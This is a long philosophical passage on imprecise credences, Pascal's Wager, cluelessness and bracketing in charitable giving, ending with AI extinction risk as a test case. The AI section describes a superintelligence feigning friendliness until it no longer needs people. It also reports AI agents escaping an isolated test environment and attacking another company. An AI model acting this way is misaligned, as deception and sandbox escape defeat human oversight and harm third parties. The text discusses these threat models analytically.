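A smaller interval makes it easier to see why. Suppose the colleague's credence in a catastrophe runs from just above 0 to 0.01, and an alarm goes off that is 99 times as likely to sound if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The top of the interval, 0.01, is odds of 1 to 99, so the alarm raises it to even odds. Then a second, independent alarm with the same 99-to-1 ratio goes off.

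| Member's credence at first | After one alarm | After two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 100 million |
| 0 (if included) | 0 | 0 |

Every member above zero rises with each alarm, and enough alarms would bring any one of them close to 1. But the set has no lowest member, so however many alarms go off, some member started low enough to remain below one in a trillion. After the first alarm the interval runs from just above 0 to 0.5, and after the second from just above 0 to 0.99. Including zero adds one member that never moves, and it changes neither bound.

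This weakens Duncan's charge against the skeptical agnostic in particular. He calls her dogmatic because her lower bound is stuck at zero, but so is the lower bound of the agnostic who excludes zero and has to take the Wager. They still differ in that enough evidence would raise any given member above zero to a high probability, while no amount would raise the member at zero. But neither agnostic will ever have all her members assign the catastrophe a probability of even one in a trillion.

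The alarms did change her interval, raising its top from 0.01 to 0.99. She can learn that a catastrophe may be very likely, but not that it is. Evidence against a catastrophe can tell her more. If the alarm had stayed silent, and silence were 99 times as likely without a catastrophe, the top of her interval would have fallen to about one in 10,000. Enough silence would make her practically certain that there was no danger, so although her interval looks neutral, it can lead her to disbelief but never to belief. Neiva points out that if an interval that includes zero ever shrinks to a single number, that number has to be zero. He also observes that evidence for a claim can widen the interval, as the alarms did here, and leave the person less certain than before.

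The inertia comes from having no positive lower bound, so the remedy is to set one. If the colleague's interval started at one in a billion, five alarms would raise its lower bound to about 0.9. Hájek and Jackson mention using an infinitesimal lower bound to exclude zero, but this wouldn't help because ordinary evidence can't raise it to a non-infinitesimal probability. A bound of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would help only in principle.

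Rinard admits that any exact endpoint, such as one in a billion, seems arbitrary. There is no lowest number that might be the person's credence, just as there is no first shade on the spectrum that might count as red. She therefore suggests using an interval only to rule out the numbers outside it as the person's credence, without implying anything about the numbers inside. Several intervals can then be accurate for the same person, and narrower ones are more informative. The colleague can say "not below one in a billion" without claiming that her opinion has a boundary there.

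She could also keep the low members and change how she learns. After five alarms, the member at 0.01 has predicted far better than the member at zero, because it gave that run of alarms about 95 million times the probability. If she drops members that predict this badly, the bottom of her interval will rise, and a voice from the sky can convert even the skeptical agnostic. But she then needs a cutoff for dropping members, and she no longer learns by conditionalization alone.

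Inertia shows that a person can't combine an interval that goes down to zero with strict conditionalization and still expect evidence to convince her. Although this combination looks modest before she has any evidence, it looks absurd after she has seen four billion green marbles. But inertia doesn't show that everyone who says "it could be as low as zero" has closed her mind.

### Choosing without a precise credence

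An imprecise credence usually gives each option a range of expected values, so "maximize expected value" no longer settles what to do. Neiva compares five rules that could replace it. To illustrate them, suppose a religious life is worth 50 and a secular one 60 if God does not exist. If God exists, a secular life is still worth 60, because the example includes no hell, but a religious life earns an infinite reward.

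| Rule | An option is permissible if | Credence in God from one in a trillion to 0.01 | Credence in God from 0 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | its lowest expected value is at least as high as any other option's lowest | Must wager | Must not wager |
| Maximax | its highest expected value is at least as high as any other option's highest | Must wager | Must wager |
| E-admissibility | some member rates it at least as high as all the other options | Must wager | May do either |
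| Maximality | for each other option, some member rates it at least as high as that one | Must wager | May do either |
| Interval dominance | its highest expected value is at least as high as every other option's lowest | Must wager | May do either |

When the interval excludes zero, every probability in it gives wagering an infinite expected value, so all five rules require wagering. If the interval includes zero, wagering's lowest expected value is 50, compared with 60 for the secular life. Maximin ranks options by their lowest expected value, so it forbids wagering. Maximax still requires it because wagering's highest expected value is infinite. The other three rules let her do either, because the secular life has the higher expected value at zero and wagering has the higher one at every other probability in the interval.

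These results depend on the secular life being better in a world without God. If the religious life were worth 70, all five rules would require wagering even with zero in the interval. Neiva thinks which life is better is partly an empirical question, and notes Jeff Jordan's argument that religious people are better off even if God doesn't exist. Pascal's own argument was supposed to work without comparing the two lives in this way.

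E-admissibility and maximality can differ only when there are at least three options. Suppose one bet pays $10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, another pays $10 if it lands tails, and a third option is a sure $4. The person's credence in heads runs from 0.2 to 0.8. At every credence in that range, one of the bets has an expected value of at least $5, so the sure $4 is never the best option and E-admissibility forbids it. But the $4 is better than the bet on heads at a credence of 0.2, and better than the bet on tails at 0.8, so maximality permits it.

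Duncan uses two other rules to argue that the skeptical agnostic should wager. Under minimax regret, she avoids the option that could fall furthest short of the alternative. Declining the Wager could fall infinitely short, while wagering could fall short by only 10, so she should wager. The optimism-pessimism rule takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected values. Wagering's best expected value is infinite, so its average is infinite too, and again she should wager. Neither result is surprising, since under both rules the infinite reward outweighs everything else, as it did in Pascal's own calculation.

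Maximin is the only one of these rules under which the skeptical agnostic should not wager, and Duncan gives a good reason to distrust it. Suppose one lottery pays $100 if a red ball comes up and $200 otherwise, and another pays $99 for red and $10,000 otherwise. Someone who knows nothing about the balls and follows maximin would choose the first lottery, because its worst prize is $1 higher. Duncan cites the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable only when the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the worst result of the chosen option is quite satisfactory, and the worst results of the others are intolerable. A religious life in a godless world is seldom intolerable, so the Wager doesn't fit these conditions well.

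Maximin can also require the agnostic to wager if God punishes unbelief. In the example, she loses 10 by wasting her life on religion. If her credence in God ranges from 0 to 0.01, maximin requires her to wager once the punishment for a secular life exceeds 1,000, because a 0.01 chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as losing 10. If hell is infinitely bad, any upper bound above zero is enough. E-admissibility would still allow her to live a secular life, because her range includes zero, and a credence of zero gives no weight to hell or heaven.

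The permissive rules have problems too. Duncan describes one ticket that has a chance between 0 and 2/3 of paying $3,000, and another that has a chance between 1/3 and 1 of paying $5,997. The first ticket's expected value is at most $2,000, and the second's is at least $1,999. Because these ranges overlap by a dollar, interval dominance permits either choice, though almost anyone would take the second ticket.

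Elga raised a harder problem, which Neiva mentions. Suppose the colleague's credence in some claim runs from 0.1 to 0.9. She is offered a bet that wins her $15 if the claim is true and loses her $10 if it is false, and straight afterwards a second bet with those payoffs swapped. Taking both guarantees her $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at some credences in her range, so the permissive rules let her refuse both, and maximin makes her refuse both if she considers them separately. Someone with a precise credence would never refuse both, because she would refuse the first only if her credence were below 0.4 and the second only if it were above 0.6. The colleague can secure the $5 by treating the two bets as a single choice, but then her decision about the second has to depend on what she did about the first.

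Even when the interval excludes zero, Pascal's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because all five rules also permit tossing a coin to decide whether to wager. Neiva doubts that an imprecise agnostic can use Schlesinger's tie-breaker, because the agnostic would need a reason to pick one probability from her interval. I don't think she needs to pick one, because the coin toss halves the chance of the reward on every probability in the interval. Wagering outright is therefore more likely to win it.

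Whether an interval includes zero matters this much only because the reward is infinite. Suppose, in the case of the 100-life measure, that the colleague's credence in the catastrophe runs up to 0.01. Taking the measure loses 100 lives at every credence in her interval. Declining it loses 80 million expected lives at the highest credence and almost none at credences close to zero. Maximin requires the measure, maximax forbids it, and the other three rules permit either choice. These verdicts are the same whether the interval includes zero or stops just short of it. The five rules agree on taking the measure only if her whole interval lies above the break-even point of 12.5 in a billion.

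## Putting nearer-term issues first while agnostic

The colleague who said "I don't know" has gone back to working on malaria. But if she doesn't know how likely the catastrophe is, it might be fairly likely, so she still needs a reason to put malaria first.

### Why not knowing is a reason to act

Chappell considers himself agnostic about existential risk, and he thinks agnostics in particular should take it seriously. Someone estimating the risk could point out that humanity has never wiped itself out, or infer from the silence of the galaxy that something usually destroys intelligent species before they spread. She could also defer to experts on each danger, or judge the arguments herself. Chappell doesn't know which approach is best, so he divides his credence among them, and some of them produce alarming estimates.

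Suppose an agnostic takes four estimates of the risk of extinction seriously and gives each a credence of one quarter.

(1/100 + 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 + 1/100,000,000) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.25%

Her credence in extinction is then about 1 in 400, although three of the four estimates are far lower. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 20 million expected deaths. The highest estimate accounts for 99 per cent of the total, so replacing the other three with zero would change almost nothing. Even if she cut her credence in the highest estimate from a quarter to 1 per cent, her overall credence would be about 1 in 10,000. Chappell says a good objection could easily lower his own figure from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but he can't imagine one that would succeed against every approach.

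He concludes only that society should spend something on investigating and reducing the risk of extinction. He thinks 0.001 per cent of its resources would be imprudently little and 99.9 per cent would be fanatical. Similarly, he hopes that a nuclear power plant near his home would employ safety engineers, even though he trusts that its chance of failing catastrophically in his lifetime is below one in 1,000.

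The agnostic may answer that she refuses to put a number on anything so uncertain. Chappell has argued against this too, while defending charities that reduce shrimp suffering. People often dismiss these charities because nobody can measure shrimp suffering precisely. Chappell replies that donors have to choose between causes anyway, and that whatever they leave out for lack of a precise number counts for nothing, which he thinks is worse than using a rough estimate.

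Some of Chappell's readers objected that an invented number is just a hunch. Another pointed out that a person can suspend judgment about the total effects of her actions and choose for some other reason. Chappell agreed that people should trust uncertain numbers less, and said he was attacking only the view that such things can't be quantified even in principle.

Leaving a value unknown is different from setting it to zero. If one charity saves 200 lives and another saves an unknown number, a donor can't yet say which is better, but she could if the second saved none. If she then chooses the first charity because only its number is known, she has treated the unknown number as zero, so she needs some other reason for her choice.

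### A donor with a million dollars

Such reasons can be tested on an invented case. A donor can give $1 million either to a health program that distributes bed nets or to a safety project that tries to make human extinction less likely. The health program saves one life for every $5,000, or 200 lives in all. The $5,000 is a round figure close to the charity evaluator GiveWell's 2018 estimate of about $4,500, which *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) quotes.

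We assume for now that the safety project removes one ten-thousandth of whatever risk there is. If the donor gives the four estimates equal credence, the expected death toll is 20.2 million, and the project prevents 2,020 of those deaths in expectation. That is ten times what the health program achieves, even without counting future generations. If she wants to maximize expected value, she should fund the safety project.

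### Estimates without weights

The donor got an average by giving each estimate a credence of one quarter. She might instead say that she has no idea how much credence each deserves, and that equal shares would be as arbitrary as any others. Without weights, she can't average the estimates.

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved by the safety project | Expected lives saved by the health program |
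|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 200 |
| 1 in a million | 0.8 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.008 | 200 |

The safety project is better only in the first row. As with the earlier choices under imprecise credences, maximin requires her to fund the health program, and the more permissive rules let her fund either. So this reason changes the verdict, but under the permissive rules it only allows her to put health first and doesn't favor doing so.

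Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) support her refusal to average in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They think it is close to incoherent to admit that any precise probability would be arbitrary and then demand a precise probability for each candidate probability.

She can lose this defense even without precise weights. If she gives the 1 in 100 estimate a credence of at least 2.5 per cent, the safety project saves at least 200 expected lives, and every rule favors it. Not knowing whether the estimate deserves 5 per cent or 50 per cent doesn't help her, because both are high enough. To keep the defense, she has to say that the estimate might deserve less than 2.5 per cent, which is reasonable if she finds it flimsy but harder to justify if she has just described it as a serious possibility.

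### Not knowing which way an act points

So far the donor has known that the safety project helps. In practice she may not know this, since a project meant to reduce a risk can increase it. Kollin and colleagues give examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens could help someone build a weapon, and publicity about catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

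Philosophers call someone clueless when she can't tell which of two acts would have the better consequences overall. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of this problem from a serious one.

The harmless form affects even trivial acts. If a man helps an old lady across the road, he changes the timing of both their journeys. They then delay other people by a few seconds, which can determine which sperm fertilizes an egg. The man may therefore change who is born, and everything those people go on to do. Greaves denies that such effects fade over time. They don't simply cancel out either. If 10,000 unforeseen effects each add or subtract one unit at random, the total will on average end up about 80 units away from zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit to the old lady.

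These effects matter to how things turn out, but they don't change the difference in expected value between helping her and walking past. Helping might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might walking past, and the man has no reason to think either is more likely. The two possibilities have equal probabilities, so they cancel out.

The serious form arises when there are real reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves's example is bed nets. Saving children may increase the population, or it may lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population may strain resources, or it may produce more inventions. Foreign charity may also reduce the pressure on governments to run their own health services. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the donor can't assume they balance.

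Mogensen applies this problem to a choice that most donors would find easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a sick child in the United States, which is more than the nets cost per young life saved. Yet he argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets. The nets might change the chance of extinction, in a direction nobody knows, and with so many future lives at stake even a minute change could outweigh the lives saved now. If the wish has higher expected value under at least one probability function in her set, maximality permits her to fund it.

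A stricter rule might forbid the wish if she had more options. Mogensen points out that if the nets did harm by increasing the population, paying for family planning would do more good than granting a wish. If she had an alternative like that for every way the nets might do harm, E-admissibility would forbid the wish, as it forbade the sure $4 earlier. But he doubts that anyone can find alternatives with strong enough evidence and few enough side effects. He also admits that he can't prove a rational person's probabilities must be spread so widely, and that he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are right.

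If Mogensen is correct, cluelessness isn't a reason to prefer the malaria charity either. The donor can't dismiss the safety project because its long-run effects are unclear and then ignore that the long-run effects of the nets are unclear too.

DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, goes further, arguing that we can't justify preferring any act to any other based on its total consequences. To prefer one act, he says, we would have to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would rate it higher. He thinks our understanding of the consequences is too coarse for us to form that expectation, partly because there are important possibilities nobody has thought of yet.

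One objection he considers is that our judgments need only be slightly better than chance. In the donor's case, very slightly better would do. If the safety project either lowers the risk by one part in 10,000 or raises it by the same amount, and she is 55 per cent confident that it lowers it, the expected gain is

(0.55 − 0.45) × 2,020 = 202 lives

which just beats the health program. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that our judgments about total consequences are even that good. People do have some skill at forecasting events in the near future, but people who try to improve the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. He doesn't think anyone knows how to weigh the first fact against the second.

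Another objection is that unknown effects should cancel out, since we have no idea which way they point. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing their direction doesn't mean they balance exactly. Discovering a new consequence should change our view of the ones still undiscovered, and there is no reason to think the balance would survive.

Perhaps the strongest doubt about DiGiovanni's argument is that it seems to prove too much. Hardly anybody said during the COVID-19 pandemic that the long-run effects of vaccines were too obscure for us to know whether to distribute them. DiGiovanni replies that we are clueless only past a certain point. People can trust their judgment where they understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases, and he thinks neither is true of an act's total effects on the whole future. This explains how a doctor can know that a vaccine will save lives,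 but it doesn't let her say that vaccinating people makes the world better overall. Many readers will be surer that it does than they are of any premise in his argument. *Announcing*, by the organizers of a competition for critiques, says that there had been little public response to his work and no definitive answer.

### Whether cluelessness drops out

Chappell thinks an agnostic shouldn't be certain that she is clueless. She might give some credence to the view that nobody can predict the long-run effects of an act, and some to the view that things which look good, such as preventing a nuclear war, will probably turn out well in the long run too. He sees little support for the opposite view, that things which look good will probably turn out badly. Since the first view offers no guidance, he thinks she should act on the second.

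For instance, the donor might be 90 per cent confident that she is clueless about the safety project and 10 per cent confident in a view on which it saves 2,020 lives. If being clueless means an expected gain of zero, she gets

(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 2,020) = 202 lives

and the safety project narrowly wins. This is the right way to handle the harmless form of cluelessness, where the possibilities really do balance.

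In the serious form, being clueless means that the expected gain could be anything within some range, not that it is zero. If that range runs from 2,020 lives lost to 2,020 saved, the sum runs from 1,616 lost to 2,020 saved, and she still can't say whether the safety project is better than the health program.

Chappell's reply may still work if the range is narrower or the donor's confidence is higher. If she gave the two views equal credence, and the range ran only from 1,000 lost to 1,000 saved, the sum would run from 510 to 1,510, and the safety project would win at every point in that range. So cluelessness can't automatically be ignored, but it doesn't always prevent a verdict. The donor has to say how bad she thinks the project could be, as well as how unsure she is.

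### Bracketing

Many people would like to tell the donor to act on the effects she can judge and ignore those she can't. Kollin and colleagues call this idea bracketing and try to turn it into an exact rule. The simpler of their two versions has four steps.

1. List everybody whom the choice might affect.
2. For each of them, compare the options under every probability function in the set that represents the donor's opinion.
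3. Set aside anyone for whom different probability functions favor different options.
4. Compare the total expected values for the people who remain.

Their example has a child who could get a net, a child who could get a wish, and one "beneficiary" who stands for all future generations. Future generations get −100 if the world depletes its resources and 50 if it doesn't.

| | Child who could get a net | Child who could get a wish | Probability of depletion | Expected value for future generations | Total |
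|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund nets | 10 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| Fund a wish | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 |

(Kollin and colleagues start the first range of probabilities at 0.3. But the nets would then never be better for future generations than the wish, so the donor wouldn't be clueless about them. Starting at 0.2 gives the case they intend.)

The donor can't choose on the totals alone, because 6 lies between −60 and 30. Bracketing sets future generations aside, since the nets are better for them on some of her probabilities and the wish is better on others. That leaves the two children, to whom the nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so she should fund the nets.

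This version can go wrong when people's fortunes are linked. Suppose option A gives 1 to Clara and 10 to either David or Emma, depending on the flip of a coin of unknown bias. Option B gives nothing to Clara and 20 to whichever of David and Emma would have got nothing under A. B always produces a total of 20, and A only 11. But since the coin's bias is unknown, the donor can't say which option is better for David, or which is better for Emma. The donor therefore sets both of them aside and chooses A for Clara's sake.

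Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, based on the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. With Clara, David and Emma, the comparison is clear for all three together, so nobody is set aside and B wins. With the nets and the wish, the largest such group is the two children, so the nets still win.

Both versions can produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose three policies affect a child and a village.

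| | Child | Village |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | anything from −10 to 20 |
| Z | 2 | 0 |

Y beats X because the comparison for the village is unclear and the child does better. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because everything is clear in that comparison and 10 is more than 2. Someone who applied bracketing one choice at a time could therefore lose money on a series of swaps, just as people who ignore small probabilities can. Kollin and colleagues reply that she should compare whole plans. She first rules out any plan containing a choice that is worse under all her probabilities, and uses bracketing only to choose among the rest. This protects her from paying for swaps that leave her where she started, though they aren't confident that it is the best version of bracketing. They suspect it may fail when she could gather information that would change whom she sets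 aside.

Suppose the donor's $1 million would provide nets for 400,000 people and save 200 of them, reducing each recipient's chance of dying by 1 in 2,000. The safety project would change everyone's chance of dying by about 1 in 4 million, but she doesn't know whether it would raise or lower that chance. The nets are clearly better for each person who would get one. She is clueless about which option is better for everybody else, so she sets them aside and funds the health program.

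This result gives an agnostic at the malaria charity the positive reason she would hope for to put health first. But it depends on treating each person separately. If she counted humanity as a single beneficiary, the 200 lives would be absorbed into a possible gain or loss of 2,020, and she would be clueless again. Kollin and colleagues consider several ways of dividing up the world, including by regions of space and time, because future people's existence depends on what we do now. Someone who uses bracketing has to explain why her way of dividing it is the right one.

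She also gives zero decision weight to everyone she sets aside, which is what Chappell accused people of doing when they refuse to quantify. Unlike them, she states a reason, which is that she can't tell what would help the people she sets aside. If she became confident that the safety project reduced the risk, she would have to count those people again.

### How much the money changes the risk

A donor who is sure that a safety project helps can still prefer the health program if the project helps too little. She can know that a risk is large without knowing how much another $1 million would reduce it. The table shows how much of the risk the project would have to remove to save 200 expected lives.

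| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Share of the risk the project must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 1 part in 400,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 part in 4,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 1 part in 40 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | Impossible |

If she averages the four estimates, the project has to remove about one part in 100,000 of the risk to match the health program. At one part in a million, it would save 20 expected lives, a tenth as many as the health program. So she can accept everything Chappell says about the size of the risk and still fund the nets.

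Mogensen gives the donor some reason for pessimism. He argues that there is no good evidence that efforts to shape the far future work, and that we shouldn't expect any soon because the results would take too long to observe. People have to rely on guesses instead, and such guesses have done badly where anyone has been able to check them. But a lack of good evidence for an effect doesn't show that the effect is small. If the donor has no idea how much the project achieves, she can't cite a small effect as her reason and has to rely on one of her others.

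Philosophers disagree sharply about what a reasonable lower limit would be. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill doubted that any reasonable set of probabilities could include one on which work against AI risks saves only 0.001 lives per $100. That is 10 lives per $1 million, a twentieth of what the health program saves here. Kollin and colleagues think this view is far too confident, given how little anyone knows about the long-term effects of such work.

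Counting future people makes the small-effect argument harder to defend. If surviving this century would allow just ten future lives for each person alive now, and those lives count equally, a project that saves 20 present lives would be worth 220 lives in total, more than the nets.

The donor could also benefit from finding out more. Suppose the project removes exactly one part in 100,000 of the risk. Averaging the four estimates, she expects it to save 202 lives. If a study could tell her which estimate was right, she would fund the project if the risk was 1 in 100, saving an expected 800 lives, and fund the nets otherwise.

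(¼ × 800) + (¾ × 200) = 350 lives

The study would raise the expected number of lives saved by her million dollars from 202 to 350. No real study could settle the question so neatly, but even a partial answer would have some value. This supports Chappell's claim that agnostics should want research into the risk, even if they wouldn't yet pay to reduce it.

### Leaving the work to other people

Chappell's argument is about what society should fund, so it doesn't imply that every person should work on preventing extinction. Someone who lives near a nuclear plant can hope that it has good safety engineers without becoming one. Chappell says that even if he lived near one, he would worry more about dying in a car crash. The colleague at the malaria charity may have spent years learning how to distribute nets and might be useless at preventing pandemics.

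The argument about skills doesn't apply to money, but a donor can make a similar one because the first projects funded are usually the most effective. Suppose the first safety project saves 2,020 expected lives and each further project saves half as many as the one before.

| Safety project | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| First | 2,020 |
| Second | 1,010 |
| Third | 505 |
| Fourth | 253 |
| Fifth | 126 |

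A sensible society would fund four of them before the health program, so a donor should buy nets only once all four are funded. Two donors with the same values and the same beliefs about the risk may therefore choose differently depending on when they give, and putting health first doesn't necessarily reflect doubt about extinction.

But this argument works only if somebody else is doing the work. If every donor assumes the others have paid for the four projects, nobody will pay for any. The donor therefore has to know roughly how much money the field already gets and how quickly further money becomes less useful, which is a lot for an agnostic to know. She should also be willing to support public spending on the risk, because her reason for not contributing is that other people should.

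### Moral views that leave a choice

The donor might also reject the assumption that she must do as much good as possible. Mogensen notes that common sense seems to permit giving to any minimally decent charity. On this view, she may fund the nets because her sister nearly died of malaria, or simply because she cares about the disease.

Theron Pummer and Joe Horton have argued that this freedom is narrower than it looks. A person may be free not to give, but if she gives and has no special ties to any charity, she should choose the one that helps others most. Horton adds that good data are readily available, which is a fair point about choosing between two health charities. Mogensen doubts that it applies to efforts to shape the far future, where such data don't exist, so the argument gives the donor little reason to switch from nets to the safety project.

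Chappell thinks people should spend at least some of their resources on doing as much good as possible, though he doesn't say how much. He gave $1,000 to a shrimp charity even though he supposed that projects aimed at the long-term future had greater expected value, because he found it comforting to spread his giving.

DiGiovanni offers a different reason for setting aside total consequences. Even if nobody can compare them, other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people's choices. A donor who can't tell how bed nets will affect the next thousand years can still respond to a child who needs one. This may best explain why cluelessness doesn't stop decent people from acting.

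Extinction still matters, however. Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the children who sleep under the nets, so someone who cares about people alive today, or about those children in particular, still has a reason to prevent it. Moral freedom may allow the donor to choose the health program, but she can't claim there was no reason to prevent extinction instead.

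### When agnosticism is really zero weight

An agnostic who puts malaria first should be able to say what would change her mind. For the donor, the answer is different for each reason she might have for putting malaria first.

| Her reason for funding the health program | What would lead her to fund the safety project |
|---|---|
| She can't weigh the estimates of the risk | Giving the 1 in 100 estimate a credence of at least 2.5% |
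| She can't tell whether the project helps | Becoming at least 55% confident that it does |
| The project changes the risk too little | Evidence that it removes more than one part in 100,000 |
| Other people already do enough | Learning that one of the first four projects has no money |
| Morality leaves her free to choose | A change in what she cares about, or a project that costs her almost nothing |

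The exact figures are invented for the example, but a real agnostic should be able to give rough equivalents. If no evidence about the risk, the project or other donors would change her mind, she is giving the scenario zero weight, even if she calls herself agnostic.

If she rejects the safety project because nobody knows its long-run effects, she also shouldn't praise the nets for making societies richer in fifty years. If she uses bracketing, she has to set aside the uncertain benefits of both.

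The 100-life measure from earlier is a harder test for her. It removes the risk completely, so she can't say that it might backfire or that it achieves too little. If nobody else will take the measure, she can't leave it to others either. Her best remaining defense is that she can't weigh the four estimates. At the lowest of them, 1 in 100 million, the measure saves 80 expected lives at a loss equivalent to 100, so the permissive rules let her decline it. But if the loss fell to 50 lives, the measure would be worth taking on every estimate she considers possible. Unless she objects morally to that loss, she could refuse only by ignoring the catastrophe.

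## Extinction from AI as a test case

People have taken all these attitudes in a public argument about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. The usual fear is that companies will build a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms people at almost every mental task, and then lose control of it. In May 2023, prominent researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a call to make reducing this risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics accused people who worry about this of falling for Pascal's Wager, and one critic was himself accused of inferring safety from ignorance, but both accusations are partly unfair.

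### "Not an impossibility"

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI hypothetical and asked regulators to focus on present dangers such as mass surveillance and disinformation. They gave reasons for thinking extinction extremely unlikely, but they did not assign it a credence of zero, since they accepted that it is "not an impossibility".

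They observe that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI systems don't compete with people for resources, because people supply their electricity and chips. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and want to keep people alive, at least until machines ran every mine, chip factory and power station. It couldn't kill people on a large scale without control of weapons of mass destruction. The researchers call such developments checkpoints, because each would warn people that the risk was becoming real and give them a chance to intervene.

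So they argue for their small credence and can name evidence that would raise it, which is more than the colleague with a credence of zero could do. But their argument depends on the warnings coming in time, and a system that understood its dependence on people would have a reason to seem friendly until it no longer needed them. People can also lose control of AI systems long before machines run the economy. SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes how OpenAI's AI agents left an isolated test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, though they still relied on people for their chips and power.

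Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritizing extinction with Pascal's Wager. The comparison is a good objection to anyone who says the probability doesn't matter, but the signatories don't need to treat extinction as infinitely bad. A 1 per cent risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, whose harms are finite.

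The essay argues that researchers who really believed in the risk would want to stop all AI research, and that most researchers don't want to. But somebody can take a 5 per cent risk seriously and still think the benefits are worth it, or stay in the field to make AI safer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told interviewers that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania. Opinion may also have changed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

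The essay supports continuing some research on extinction and denies only that it should be a global priority. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticizes, was blunter and told people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday". Richards and colleagues don't say how small they think the risk is or how much research would be enough, so it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement with the statement is about the probability of extinction and how much is only about the budget.

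### Radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen took the agnostic position, saying that nobody knows whether AI will cause human extinction. His argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) has roughly six steps.

1. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
2. So every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction.
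3. People who argue about extinction at length become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways in which society might hold together.
4. Turning away from AI wouldn't preserve the calm of recent decades, because that calm is ending anyway.
5. Going ahead offers enormous benefits, including help with other existential risks, and it keeps the lead with the United States instead of China.
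6. So we should "take the plunge", while some people work on making AI safe.

Scott Alexander replied the same year in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarized the argument as "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine", and tried to find a stronger version. In one such version, the starting estimate of the risk should be very low because inventions have almost never threatened to kill everyone. Alexander answered that a more intelligent human species has arisen about a dozen times and has wiped out its predecessor each time. That comparison would give a starting estimate near 100 per cent, and he saw no obvious way to choose between the two comparisons.

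He also considered the idea that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures. Suppose astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists or traders who want to buy uranium, or they might have dozens of other harmless reasons for visiting. Listing more of these reasons wouldn't make the ship less dangerous, so it would be silly to conclude that the chance of the aliens killing everyone is 1 per cent because it is one item on a list of a hundred.

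This is a strong objection to step 2. "AI kills everyone" covers every way that could happen, so it may be fairly likely even if each detailed story is not. Being agnostic about extinction also doesn't justify calling it "pretty unlikely".

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar problem. He says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Someone who knows nothing about ten rival explanations of the starship, only one of which can be true, would then have to give each 50 per cent, for a total of 500 per cent. His credence of 33 per cent in extinction from AI doesn't come from this rule, since he says he has thought about the question a lot.

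Alexander was also somewhat unfair to Cowen, who expected a lot of harm along with the benefits and never said that everything would be fine. Cowen had also funded some research on making AI safe. Alexander's reply leaves out that research and step 4, which is Cowen's answer to people who ask whether he would board a plane that might not land safely. If every available future is uncertain, there is no safe option equivalent to staying on the ground.

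But even if no option is safe, some may be more dangerous than others. Cowen could answer that nobody can tell which are, because AI might cause extinction or prevent it. He would then be clueless in the serious sense. Under the permissive rules for imprecise credences, he could favor going ahead, but somebody equally clueless could favor slowing down. To show that we should go ahead, he needs his further claim that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, but he says nobody can make that sort of forecast.

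He might do better to use bracketing, setting aside the effects he can't judge and relying on benefits in the next few years. He would then have to set aside his long-run worries about China too.

*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* disputes step 1. It points out that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress was unpredictable, and that the people who predicted it correctly are among those worried about controlling AI. That is some reason to listen to them. But Cowen accepts that people can forecast a technology's short-term effects, and someone who correctly predicts what AI systems will be able to do may still be wrong about how that will affect humanity.

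### One per cent as a starting point

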